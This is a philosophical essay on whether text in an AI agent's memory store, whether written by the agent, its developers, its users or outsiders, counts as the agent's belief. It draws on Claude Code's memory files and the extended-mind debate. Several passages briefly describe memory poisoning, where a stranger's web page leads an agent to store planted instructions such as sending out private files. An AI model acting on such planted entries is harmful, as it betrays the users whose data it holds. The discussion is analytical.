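# An AI agent's own notes, its developer's documents and entries inserted by others: does origin decide what the agent believes?

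## What is in an AI agent's memory, and who put it there?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as reading a file, running a command, and using the result to choose what to do next. Many agents also have a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the model. Software loads text from the store into the model's input. Each item of text in the store is called an entry. The agent writes some entries itself. Others come from the people who build or run the agent, from its users, or from strangers whose web pages and emails the agent has read.

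Philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about whether a person's notebook can hold some of that person's beliefs. The same question applies to an agent's memory store, but it is harder to answer because many different people can add text to the store. If an entry guides the agent's actions in the same way whoever supplied it, its origin may seem irrelevant to whether the agent believes it. On the other hand, a belief may have to be the believer's own in a way that a stranger's sentence is not. Choosing between these positions requires knowing something about how text enters a store and how it is retrieved.

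### Writing to a store and reading from it

A language model holds information in its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and they carry the general knowledge it gained in training. The context window holds the text the model is currently processing, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. Neither gives the agent a lasting record of its own work. Changing a single fact in the weights takes retraining or a special editing technique, which may affect the model's other abilities, and the context window is cleared when the session ends. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes every new session as beginning with "partial amnesia" unless something outside the model preserves the agent's state.

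The usual remedy is to keep the current work in the context window and put older material in a store. Zhou and colleagues sort that material into four kinds: the state of an unfinished task, records of earlier runs and how they went, general facts such as a project's conventions, and information about particular users. A store removes the limit on capacity, but memory then depends on retrieval, and an agent that fails to fetch the right entry behaves as though it had never kept it.

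A compact notation for the whole cycle comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that measures attacks on agent memory. Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write $M_t$ for the store as it stands after session $t$. The store begins empty, so $M_0 = \emptyset$. Session $t$ opens with a request $x_t$ from the user. Before the agent starts work, a read step takes the store that the previous session left behind and picks out material for this request:

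$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The symbol $\rho$ stands for whatever search method the system uses, and $c_t$ is the text that the search returns. Software joins that text to the user's request, and the model reads both together. The agent then does its work, which produces a session record $\tau_t$: the request, each action the agent took, each observation that came back from a tool, and the final response. Once the session is over, a write step combines the old store with the new record:

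$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Systems implement $U$ in different ways. Some extract short facts from the record, some write notes and link them to older notes, and others build a graph of people, things and relations. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides the write step into a "formation" operator, which produces candidate entries, and an "evolution" operator, which integrates them with what the store already holds. Systems also differ in how often they write to the store and read from it. Some read it only once, at the start of a task.

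The record $\tau_t$ combines the user's words, the agent's own remarks and the text of any web page or email that a tool returned, and $U$ operates on all of it. Yang and colleagues leave out only the text that the agent retrieved from the store, so that old entries are not copied back in at every session. Neither equation has a term for who supplied each piece of text. A builder can have $U$ write that information into each entry, but the cycle runs without it. When $U$ extracts or merges text, the stored sentence may contain wording that nobody in the session used.

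### Claude Code's two memory systems

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient real example because its memory is stored in plain text files that users can read. The agent edits files and runs commands inside a software project. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each session begins with a fresh context window, and two mechanisms carry knowledge between sessions.

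People write the files called CLAUDE.md, which contain instructions and facts that the agent should have in every session, such as build commands, coding conventions and the layout of the project. An organisation can install one for everybody who uses a machine, a team can share one through the project's repository, and an individual can keep a private one. At launch, Claude Code loads in full each file that applies to the working directory and the directories above it, except files larger than 4 MiB. It loads files in subdirectories later, when the agent accesses something there. The text reaches the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the standing instructions that come first in the context window). Anthropic describes it as context rather than enforced configuration. Claude tries to follow the text, but strict compliance isn't guaranteed, and if two files conflict it may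 pick one arbitrarily.

The other mechanism, auto memory, consists of notes that Claude writes for itself as it works. Each project has a memory directory on the user's machine, with an index file called MEMORY.md and a separate topic file for each memory. Claude marks every note as one of four types. A `user` note covers the user's role, expertise and working preferences. A `feedback` note records the user's corrections and the approaches the user confirmed. A `project` note records ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that can't be found in the code or its history. A `reference` note records where to find information outside the project, such as in an issue tracker. Claude skips what it can derive from the code and what a CLAUDE.md file already covers. It saves only information that would be useful in a later conversation, so not every session produces a note.

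At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md, or the first 25 KB if that comes sooner. Topic files stay on disk until Claude opens them. In the notation above, $\rho$ has a fixed part, which returns the same opening lines whatever the request, and a discretionary part, which returns a topic file only if the model opens it. The timing also differs from the MemoryDojo cycle, because Claude reads and writes its notes during a session.

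The division between files written by people and notes written by the model is loose, so the file containing a sentence is a poor guide to who supplied it. The /init command has Claude analyse the project and draft a CLAUDE.md file, and a user can ask Claude to add a line to an existing one. When a user asks Claude to remember a fact, Claude saves it to auto memory. One of Anthropic's examples is a request to remember that the API tests require a local instance of Redis, a database program. (API tests check the interface through which other software uses the project.) Users can also open any note in an editor and change or delete it.

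No documented field in a note's header records who supplied the content. Anthropic documents a `type` field and a `modified` field, which holds the time at which Claude wrote the file. A sample note in Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory*, a guide to the same files, has a name, a description and a type. The `feedback` type comes closest to identifying a source, since a correction presumably came from the user, but it does not separate the user's words from Claude's interpretation of them. A `project` note might come from a conversation, a document or a web page. The documentation describes the time stamp only for files that Claude writes, so a hand edit may leave even less of a record. Claude may mention a source in the body of a note, but the documented format does not require it.

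Claude Code does check the origin of whole files at one point. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, and the first time a project's instructions try to import one from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval. Anthropic says the check is meant to protect against files that other people commit to a shared project. Claude Code normally loads imports from the user's personal files without asking. The check determines whether the text may enter the context window, but it doesn't attach a lasting record of origin to each sentence.

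Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, is aimed at businesses and keeps fuller records, with a version history for every memory. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each change adds a version that records the kind of change (created, modified or deleted) and whether it was made by an agent in a session, a human user, the holder of an API key or an automated service account. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents this log as a way for developers to tell which agent and session a memory came from.

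This helps answer part of the question, but the actor in the log is whoever changed the store. If a user dictates a sentence and the agent saves it, the log records the session, not the user who started it. A developer could look up the session and trace the sentence back to the conversation, but the log entry alone would not show where the content came from or whether anyone had accepted it as true.

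### Otto, Inga and the idea of a stored belief

These details matter to more than engineers because entries may be more than reference material that an agent looks up now and then. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that stored text can be more than this, using the example of two people who visit a museum.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. It seems clear that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Philosophers call a belief that a person holds while not thinking of it a standing belief, and one that the person is currently thinking of an occurrent belief. At any given moment, most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs.

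Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because his notebook held the information that she holds in memory.

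Clark and Chalmers argue from how we explain actions. Inga's desire to see the exhibition and her standing belief about the address explain her walk, and the same desire and belief explain Otto's. An opponent can reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the address itself when he read it. But Otto uses the notebook constantly, so the opponent must add the same extra step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. We don't explain Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory, and Clark and Chalmers think the extra step is just as unnecessary for Otto. "What makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays," they write. They add the case of Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and on their view he also believes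 something different from Otto, a difference that lies entirely in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers judge Otto's access to his notebook by whether the information is easily available in most situations where it is relevant. The obvious objections about how secure that access is apply to Inga's memory too. A thief could take the notebook, just as a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility does not mean she lacks the belief. Otto cannot read in the shower, just as Inga cannot recall much while asleep. Clark and Chalmers would be much more reluctant to say Otto had a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook once.

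Clark and Chalmers draw from the case a set of conditions that make it natural to say Otto believes what is in his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it has relevant information, he can get at that information directly and easily, and he automatically endorses an entry when he retrieves it, without checking it. They add a further condition, which they call arguable, that Otto consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time and that it is in the notebook for that reason. These conditions can be met to different degrees, and the less they are met, the less apt it is to speak of belief. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe new information that somebody else had put into his notebook, but they do not answer the question.

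It is now common to compare an AI agent's memory to a notebook. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens the logs and facts that an agent keeps outside the model to a notebook of this kind. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) applies the conditions most closely, and treats easy access as a question of speed. A store inside the agent's own process responds in roughly 100 microseconds and one across a network in about 110 milliseconds, while a single reasoning step takes about a second. The fast store is in effect available whenever the agent reasons, but whether the agent consults it and acts on what it finds depends on how the builder designed the agent's loop.

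In one of Khan and Lipizzi's tasks, agents with a fast store wrote up to 17 items to it and read from it once per run, through a window of eight entries. They recalled 3.6 to 4.8 of five facts on average, depending on the model, and every fact they missed was in the store but outside what the single read returned. Khan and Lipizzi class this as a failure of automatic endorsement. It looks more like a failure of constancy, since Otto can't accept or reject a page he hasn't opened. They do acknowledge that constancy includes regular use, and they describe another agent that satisfies it by design, because ordinary program code checks the store before every action.

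The text that Claude Code loads at launch largely meets the standards of constancy and easy access, because it is in the context window at the start of every session. A topic file meets them less well, because the agent has to think to open it. Automatic endorsement is harder to judge from the documentation. When Claude treats text as context, it may accept the text without checking or weigh it against other evidence, and finding out which requires experiments.

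Not everyone who uses the comparison accepts its philosophical conclusion. Zhou and colleagues take from Clark and Chalmers the engineering lesson that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice, but they don't commit to the stronger claims about minds. Khan and Lipizzi defend a claim about function, not about conscious experience. They also discuss an objection by the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argued in 2001 that no degree of coupling between a thinker and a resource shows that the resource is part of the thinking rather than an input to it. Anyone who accepts that objection in full will deny that a stored entry is ever an agent's belief, even if the agent discovered the fact and wrote the note itself. The dispute about origin therefore arises only if at least some entries can be beliefs.

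### Source, writer and endorser

"Who put it there?" can have several correct answers for a single entry. The source is where the content came from, the writer is whoever or whatever recorded it in the store, and the endorser is whoever accepted it as true. Together these make up the entry's provenance. Otto normally both writes and endorses what is in his notebook, while the source may be a friend, a newspaper or a sign on a wall. People get a large part of what they believe from others, so an outside source doesn't by itself stop something from being a belief.

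For an agent, the three coincide less often. Suppose its store contains the sentence "the API tests need a local Redis instance", and the project's code does not make this obvious. The sentence could have arrived by any of four routes.

The agent may have saved the sentence as a note after it ran the tests, saw a connection fail, started Redis and saw the tests pass. Or a developer, meaning here someone who builds or operates the agent, may have written it in a document for the agent to consult. A user may have told the agent to remember it. Or the agent may have found it on an outsider's web page while looking for something else, along with wording that led the agent to save it. Attackers use this last route to plant harmful instructions, but the sentence here is harmless whichever route it took.

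| Route | Source | Writer | Endorser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found it out | The agent's own test runs | Agent | Agent, if saving a note counts as accepting it |
| A developer's document states it | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A user dictated it | User | Agent | User, and possibly the agent |
| An outsider's web page led the agent to save it | Outsider | Agent | Uncertain: possibly the agent, possibly nobody |

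The agent is the writer on every route except the developer's document. Calling an entry the agent's own note, meaning that the agent composed and saved it, therefore identifies its writer but not its source. An inserted entry is one that is in the store because of a user, another agent or an attacker, whether or not the agent knows it. The dictated sentence and the sentence from the web page are both inserted entries in this sense, even though the agent wrote both. A log like the one Managed Agents keeps would list an agent session as the actor for both, and for the agent's own discovery as well. In Claude Code, all three could end up as notes with the same documented fields and the same words.

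The endorser column is the hardest to fill in. The developer and the user presumably believe what they wrote or dictated, but that does not mean the agent does. When the agent saves a sentence on request, it may have accepted the sentence or only followed an instruction, and the write step looks the same either way. An outsider who puts a sentence on a web page for agents to pick up need not believe it.

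### Comparing entries that differ only in origin

In real systems, an entry's origin seldom varies without something else varying too, such as how the entry gets loaded. Suppose two projects both run Claude Code. In one, the Redis sentence is in a CLAUDE.md file that loads at launch. In the other, Claude discovered the fact and saved it in a topic file, which it has to open. If Claude starts Redis before the tests in the first project but not in the second, it may never have opened the topic file, so the difference wouldn't show that it believes its developers more readily than itself.

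Mainen (2026) argues in *The Library Theorem* that an external store extends an agent's cognition only when the agent consults it. A model that answers from its weights without checking the store is working as a closed system, whatever the store contains. An entry that the agent bypasses fails the constancy condition, whoever wrote it.

A test of origin alone must therefore hold ease of access and reliance equal. The entries should sit in the same place, or at least be equally likely to reach the context window when relevant, and the agent should consult them equally regularly and act on them equally readily. The wording should match too, since a note that begins "the user says" reveals part of its origin. Claude Code makes the match fairly easy for the three routes on which the agent writes the entry, because the same sentence can occupy the same line of MEMORY.md each time. The developer's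 sentence would have to move there from CLAUDE.md, where it has the advantage of loading in full.

Origin may affect how much an agent relies on an entry. An agent might, for example, trust its developer's documents more than its own notes. To measure that effect, an experimenter should keep access and wording fixed, vary the origin, and record how much the agent relies on each entry. The measurement would not settle the philosophical dispute, which concerns two entries that the agent relies on equally and in the same situations. The agent's behaviour then gives no reason to call one a belief and not the other, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs an argument from their history.

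## Must a belief have been endorsed before it was stored?

The most direct argument from history starts with the fourth of the conditions drawn from Otto's case, because it concerns how the information got into his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that the information "has been consciously endorsed at some point in the past" and that it "is there as a consequence of this endorsement". Philosophers call this the past-endorsement condition. It combines two requirements:

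- Acceptance: at some earlier time, Otto consciously accepted the information as true.
- Causation: the entry is in the notebook because he accepted it.

Someone can have accepted a piece of information without that being why it was stored. Suppose Otto reads in a newspaper that the museum is on 53rd Street, accepts it, and forgets it before he can write it down. A week later his niece, who knows nothing about this, copies addresses from a map into his notebook, including the museum's. Similarly, an agent may work out that the API tests need Redis and lose the discovery when the session ends, and a user may dictate the same fact for its notes the next day.

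The condition concerns who endorsed an entry, not who wrote it. If rain ruins Otto's notebook and the niece copies his entries into a new one, his acceptance of the address still explains why it is there.

Strictly, the causation condition can't hold without acceptance, since it refers back to acceptance, but a looser version can. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, reports a suggestion from the philosopher William Lycan that a person might only need to be causally responsible for the stored marks. Rupert replies that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke. She would then be responsible for every record in it, including those she has never read, and it isn't plausible that she believes them all. He thinks the condition must also require that she grasped what she was storing, and that this comes close to bringing conscious endorsement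 back. An agent's automatic write step resembles the keystroke, because the agent's work caused the entries but that doesn't show that it accepted them.

Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the condition. They suggest that a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If a surgeon altered Inga's memory so that she remembered the museum being on 51st Street, she would tell people it was there and walk there when she wanted to visit. It would be odd to deny that she believed it, although she had never accepted it before the operation.

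A footnote in "The Extended Mind" adds that the past-endorsement condition may suggest that history is "partly constitutive of belief". If so, two people who are alike in every present respect could believe different things because of their pasts. The footnote says the constancy condition may have the same implication, presumably because "rarely acts without consulting the notebook" can describe Otto's record so far. One response it offers is to remove history altogether by dropping past endorsement and reading constancy as a disposition, so that what matters is whether Otto would consult the notebook. The other is to keep a historical component as long as present features carry the main burden.

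Two entries that an agent relies on equally have the same status if history is irrelevant to belief, but their status may differ modestly if history counts. An entry that fully meets the other three conditions already has most of what belief requires, so a missing endorsement could weaken the case for calling it a belief but would not easily overturn it.

### Phone numbers and the explosion of beliefs

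The main reason for keeping the condition is that the other three are easy to meet. Rupert uses the example of directory assistance, the telephone service that gives callers other people's numbers. Otto can reach the operator easily, he calls whenever he needs a number, and he accepts whatever the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already has a belief about the phone number of every person in the directory. Rupert calls this absurd. Otto may well believe in general that the operator's numbers are correct without having a separate belief about each stranger's number. Requiring past endorsement rules out most of these beliefs, because Otto has never consciously considered most of the numbers.

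Clark, writing alone ten years after the original paper, took the danger seriously. Piredda and Di Francesco (2020), in *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, quote his remark in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) that the condition "looks too strong". But he also feared that dropping it would lead to "an unwelcome explosion of potential dispositional beliefs", as Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, quotes him. (A dispositional belief here is the same thing as a standing belief.)

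Conditions other than past endorsement might prevent the explosion. Clark's *Memento's Revenge*, which answers critics of the extended mind, lists three conditions, none of which is past endorsement. He argues that mobile access to Google would still fail them, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there. This excludes sources that people treat with caution, but Otto isn't cautious about the operator. Clark had also proposed that a resource must be personally tailored to its user. Rupert imagines Otto as a king who orders his subjects to compile a phone directory for his personal use, and hopes nobody would say that Otto therefore believes its contents.

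Piredda and Di Francesco accept some of the beliefs that Rupert finds absurd. They replace past endorsement with a condition about the present, "transparent access". A resource is transparent when its user attends to the task and hardly notices the resource, as a skilled carpenter hardly notices the hammer while driving a nail. If an electronic phone book becomes transparent to its owner and meets the first three conditions, they would count its contents as plausible extended beliefs. They exclude web pages for the same reason Clark does. Their condition is partly about how using the resource feels, which makes it hard to apply to an AI agent, since nobody knows whether using a memory store feels like anything to a language model.

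A more drastic response is to downgrade standing beliefs in general. Gertler argues that only occurrent states are straightforwardly mental, and that others count as mental only because they could become occurrent or could shape occurrent thought. Palermos explores the view that there are no dispositional beliefs at all, partly because common-sense functionalism otherwise seems to imply that we know what is on our phones before looking. If either view is right, an agent's unread notes are no more beliefs in the full sense than a stranger's unread insertions are, and origin can't distinguish them. A serious drawback is that Inga's unrecalled memory of the address wouldn't be a belief in the full sense either.

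Whether a requirement of past endorsement prevents the explosion depends on whether a person must endorse each piece of information separately. Wikforss describes someone who carries a phone everywhere and has downloaded, and accepted, everything there is to know about the Icelandic fishing industry. Does she have a standing belief that the country's marine exports grew by 14.4 per cent in 2011? If accepting a whole body of information at once counts as endorsing each part of it, the requirement does not rule this belief out. If she has to accept each item separately, it does, but it also rules out most of a long history that someone downloads and never reads. Only the item-by-item reading prevents the explosion, as Clark wanted, but it fits ordinary beliefs worst.

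### Beliefs that nobody consciously accepted

Wikforss argues that conscious endorsement isn't necessary for standing belief, because people have many ordinary standing beliefs that they never consciously endorsed. Requiring it of notebook entries therefore amounts to saying that the entries are not beliefs. The fear of an explosion can't justify the condition either, because a theory of extended belief can't be saved by adding a requirement that beliefs don't have to meet. Wikforss would prevent the explosion with a more demanding account of the role that beliefs play in explaining what people do.

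Her main evidence, that most of our beliefs are simple inferences from other beliefs we have endorsed, is weaker than it looks. Inga presumably believes that the museum is not in Boston, but she probably has no separate memory of this. The belief is implicit in what she does remember. Otto's notebook likewise needs no entry about Boston. The past-endorsement condition applies to information that is actually in the notebook, so a defender can require endorsement for explicit entries but not for their obvious consequences. Rupert similarly sets aside implicit beliefs and describes the claim about Otto as one about explicit representations.

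Wikforss has a better argument from perception. While criticising theories that tie knowledge to cognitive responsibility, she observes that people form perceptual beliefs automatically. Someone may clearly remember that a shop had a green door without having thought about the door at the time. They never decided to accept that it was green, yet they believe it as much as anything they have deliberated about. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, rejects the endorsement condition for the related reason that people can form beliefs subliminally.

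A defender might reply that Clark and Chalmers offered conditions that a case can meet to a greater or lesser degree, not strictly necessary ones, so past endorsement could count in favour of belief without being essential to it. But if a lack of endorsement makes Otto's entry somewhat less of a belief, it should do the same to the ordinary memory of the green door, and that seems wrong.

A more promising reply is that a notebook entry needs conscious acceptance, while a perceptual memory doesn't, because anyone can write anything in a notebook. What a person remembers seeing has come through processes that usually give her accurate information about her surroundings. Otto's conscious acceptance might screen his notebook entries as those processes screen what a person perceives. Both would then satisfy one general requirement, that information reaches the believer by a route that normally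 screens it.

This removes the double standard, but it also abandons the original condition, since conscious endorsement becomes one acceptable route among several. It also implies that Inga doesn't believe her altered memory after the operation, because the memory came by none of these routes, yet she still seems to believe it.

### Does the condition require consciousness to extend?

Requiring conscious endorsement causes a separate problem. According to the extended mind thesis, the boundary of the body has no special importance for belief. But if an entry can't become Otto's belief until he consciously endorses it, and the endorsement happens in his head, then the part of Otto inside the skin has special authority after all. Rupert thinks it is then more natural to regard the notebook as a tool that Otto's mind uses. This fits the more cautious theory of embedded cognition, which holds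 that thinking depends heavily on outside props but doesn't include them.

Dumitru (2008), in *The Extended Mind Hypothesis and Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that extended-mind theorists face a dilemma. If they drop the endorsement condition, they have to accept absurd attributions of belief. Keeping it risks inconsistency unless they also adopt phenomenal externalism, the view that conscious experience itself extends beyond the body. Dumitru thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to see how that view could be defended.

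Others have tried to provide one. Wheeler considers an argument from devices that let people do with touch what they normally do with sight, and another from a theory that experience is a relation between perceiver and world. He finds neither decisive. Rupert doubts that even a successful argument would help with past endorsement. If the act of endorsing could be partly outside the head, a person might count as having endorsed information merely because she would be inclined to accept it if she came across it. The unread phone numbers would then pass the test meant to exclude them.

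The dilemma is less threatening than it appears because extended-mind theorists don't need phenomenal externalism. Clark allows that conscious states may depend only on processes inside the head, and applies the extended-mind thesis to non-conscious states such as standing beliefs. According to *Do Sensorimotor Dynamics Extend the Conscious Mind?*, he argues that defenders of the thesis can and should reject extended consciousness. They can consistently say that an entry outside Otto's head is one of his beliefs and that an event inside his head made it one. Rupert concedes this, but objects that if inner consciousness determines which entries count as beliefs, there is less reason to call the notebook part of Otto's mind rather than a tool.

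A more immediate obstacle for AI agents is that nobody has established that language models are conscious. Read literally, the condition may therefore exclude every entry in every store, including the agent's own notes. To separate those notes from inserted entries, the condition would have to require some functional kind of acceptance instead of conscious endorsement, and it is unclear whether writing a note would qualify.

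### Proper function in place of endorsement

Some defenders of the extended mind have looked for a different historical condition. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Rowlands calls a function that an item has because of its history a proper function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its proper function, because pumping kept ancestral hearts in existence. An item can have a proper function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does. Artefacts have proper functions too, so the idea can apply to notebooks and software.

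Rowlands uses proper function in a test for whether a process is cognitive. A process qualifies if:

1. it processes information by manipulating and transforming structures that carry information;
2. its proper function is to make information available, to the subject or to later processing, that would otherwise be unavailable;
3. it does this by producing a representational state in the subject; and
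4. it belongs to the subject of that state.

He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are also necessary. One of his examples is a Peruvian official who keeps records in knots. The official has to remember the code but not each item, and when he picks up a knot the next day he recovers something he would otherwise have forgotten. Tying and reading the knots satisfies the first three conditions.

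The processes inside a telescope also meet these conditions when someone uses it to look at Saturn's rings, but few people would call them cognitive. Rowlands adds ownership as a condition to exclude such cases. It also excludes the phone directory, whose entries, he says, nobody owns in the relevant sense. He admits that ownership is hard to explain, but denies that it is just a matter of location. If a person's digestive tract passed through an external device, the digestion would still be theirs, because it would break down their food and supply their body with energy. Rowlands suggests that a cognitive process belongs to someone when it is properly integrated into their psychological life, and ultimately their conscious life.

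Clark made a related proposal in *Supersizing the Mind*. *Superdupersizing the Mind* (Allen-Hermanson 2013) reconstructs and criticises it together with Rowlands's proposal. Rain beating on a window may set the rhythm of a writer's thoughts, but Clark denies that it is part of the writer's thinking, because it doesn't belong to any system "selected or maintained for the support of better cognizing". Hand gestures, by contrast, feed back into the thinking that produces them, and Clark suspects that selection has favoured the whole arrangement because it helps with thinking.

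Allen-Hermanson objects that a test based on this kind of history would count too many things as parts of the mind and also exclude things that belong. Human lungs and diaphragm muscles may have adapted partly to sustain speech, which supports thought, so parts of the breathing system might count as parts of the mind. When a mutation first produces a useful feedback loop in an animal's brain, selection has not yet acted on the loop, so a strict historical test would say it isn't cognitive, even though it already works exactly as it will in later generations. Accidental duplicates of people, who have no history at all, raise the same problem.

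Cases of cognition without the right history count against Clark, who seems to treat that history as necessary, but they don't refute Rowlands, who claims only that his conditions are sufficient. Allen-Hermanson instead objects that Rowlands's notion of ownership is vague. If a process belongs to a person whenever its results are available to consciousness, then the phone directory again counts as part of the person's cognition, and Rowlands hasn't provided a stricter account of ownership.

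Allen-Hermanson also argues that history is the wrong kind of thing to explain behaviour. He imagines a man who feeds perfect counterfeit quarters into a slot machine. The machine responds to their size and weight, not their origin. He argues that the sciences mostly classify things by their causal powers, and that events in the distant past are too remote to explain how a mechanism works now. An exact duplicate of Otto, with a duplicate notebook and no past, would walk to 53rd Street just as Otto does.

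This objection is a particular problem for the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers contrasted their view with earlier theories in which a person's history helps to fix what her thoughts are about without changing what she does. They presented the notebook as active, meaning that it affects behaviour now. A historical test brings back a factor that has no such effect. Allen-Hermanson makes the same criticism of past endorsement. The other three conditions describe how Otto is disposed to behave, while the fact that he once accepted an entry adds nothing to an account of how he uses it today.

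He is right about prediction, but classifications have other purposes too. A heart that can't pump is still a heart, and biologists can call it defective because of its history. Allen-Hermanson accepts this about hearts, but replies that they share a history of selection, whereas biological memory and notebooks do not. That is a good objection to treating the two as one natural kind. It less clearly undermines function as a test for a particular memory store whose designers had a definite purpose in mind.

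### A memory file that anyone can fill

The proper function of Claude Code's MEMORY.md file is to inform the agent in later sessions. That function comes from the file's design, and it stays the same whoever supplies a particular line. If the Redis sentence is in the file, reading it makes information available to the agent, whether the agent discovered the fact, a user dictated it or it came from a stranger's web page. If the sentence is false, the file fails to perform its function but still has it.

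The past-endorsement condition excludes entries that the agent never accepted, however much the agent relies on them, but a test based on the file's function gives no reason to exclude them. Both tests appeal to history, so showing that history matters to belief isn't enough to show that inserted entries aren't beliefs. The argument also has to establish which history matters.

One could try to restore the difference by looking at each entry's purpose. An agent's own note is meant to inform its later sessions, and a developer's document has much the same purpose. An instruction planted by an attacker is meant to make the agent do something for the attacker, such as send out private files. It fails the test because of that purpose, not because the agent never accepted it. A sentence that a user dictates to inform the agent passes, even if the agent only followed an instruction to save it.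 A true sentence from a stranger's web page is harder to classify, because the stranger wrote it for one purpose and the agent's write step copied it for another. The idea of proper function doesn't determine which purpose counts.

An entry can also acquire a function after it is stored. Clark's wording covers systems that selection or design has "maintained" as well as those it first produced. Suppose a memory store regularly deletes entries that have not helped with recent tasks, and a stranger's sentence survives because it keeps proving useful. The sentence is now in the store because it helps the agent, so by a standard like Clark's it has a suitable history, even though an outsider supplied it and the agent may never have examined it.

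Ownership is the only condition in Rowlands's test that could distinguish an inserted entry from the agent's own note. But he holds that a subject owns a process because of how it is integrated into the subject's psychological life, and an agent may combine a stranger's sentence with the rest of its information as thoroughly as one of its own.

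## If two entries do the same work, can their origin matter?

Some philosophers would say that an agent already believes a sentence that a stranger put in its memory if it combines the sentence with the rest of its information and acts on it. This view comes from functionalism, the theory that something is a particular type of mental state because of the role it plays in a larger system, whatever it is made of. Origin-blind functionalism applies this theory to memory stores and holds that an entry is a belief if it now plays the role of one, however it got there.

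### The functional argument

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler sets out Clark and Chalmers's reasoning about Otto as a series of premises. Otto's brain holds some standing beliefs, which are mental states of his. The records in his notebook play the same part as these beliefs in causing and explaining what he does and consciously thinks. Anything that plays the same part as one of a person's mental states is also one of that person's mental states, so the records are mental states of Otto's. The last premise is that whatever contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind, and the argument concludes that the mind extends into the world.

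A version for the Redis sentence needs only the first half of this reasoning:

1. The agent's own note that the API tests need Redis is one of the agent's standing beliefs.
2. An inserted entry with the same sentence plays the same role in the agent's behaviour and in its other states.
3. Anything that plays the same role as one of the agent's standing beliefs is also one of its standing beliefs.
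4. Therefore the inserted entry is one of the agent's standing beliefs.

None of the premises mentions origin. Someone who thinks origin matters could reject premise 3 and say that a belief needs a suitable history as well as a suitable role. They could instead reject premise 2, either because a state's role includes its causes or because an entry's origin affects how the agent uses it later. They could also reject premise 1, but then neither entry is a belief.

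The argument applies to each entry rather than to the sentence it contains. Clark and Chalmers wrote of "information" counting as a belief, but *patrolling the minds boundaries* (2020) notes that a belief is a state that carries information, not the information itself. This correction matters when a store holds the same sentence twice, because the agent may consult one copy constantly and never open the other.

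### Twin Otto and the present

Clark and Chalmers use Twin Otto, whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street, to distinguish their view from an older theory associated with Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Someone there could be physically just like a person on Earth yet have thoughts about XYZ instead of water. Clark and Chalmers point out that this difference has no effect on how the two people move, and that it depends on history. If a person from Earth suddenly arrived on the other planet, her beliefs would still be about ordinary water.

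Clark and Chalmers call features of this kind passive, whereas the address in a notebook is active because it helps cause the walk. They suggest in a footnote that philosophers might ask "is mind in the present?" as well as whether it is in the head.

Twin Otto's past matters because he wrote down the wrong address some time ago, but that mistake affects today's walk only through the ink it left on the page. Imagine a third man who is physically identical to Twin Otto and whose notebook has the same words in the same handwriting, except that a forger wrote them. He also walks to 51st Street. Everything active in Twin Otto's case is active in his, so if a notebook entry counts as a belief because of its active role, the forged entry counts too.

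History can still matter to thought in other ways. Gertler notes that the two theories are independent and that one can consistently accept both. An entry's present role could make it a belief, while its history helps determine what the belief is about.

### Two identical Redis notes

Suppose two copies of an agent work on copies of the same project. They have the same weights and identical memory stores, including the Redis sentence in MEMORY.md. One agent discovered the fact by running the tests, and the other copied it from a stranger's web page.

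When a user asks each agent to run the tests, the same text enters each context window. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text from its weights and the text in its context window. Both agents are therefore equally likely to start Redis. They may still act differently on a particular occasion, because software often picks the next piece of text partly at random, but the origin of the note won't explain the difference.

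The MemoryDojo notation expresses this compactly. Let $H$ be the history of the store before session $t$. If the weights, the project files and everything else the agent can reach are the same, then

$$P(\tau_t \mid M_{t-1}, x_t, H) = P(\tau_t \mid M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If we know the current store and the request, learning the store's history does not help us predict what the agent will do. This is clearer for the agent than for Otto, because writing an entry might leave some trace in Otto's brain, whereas saving a note does not change the model's weights.

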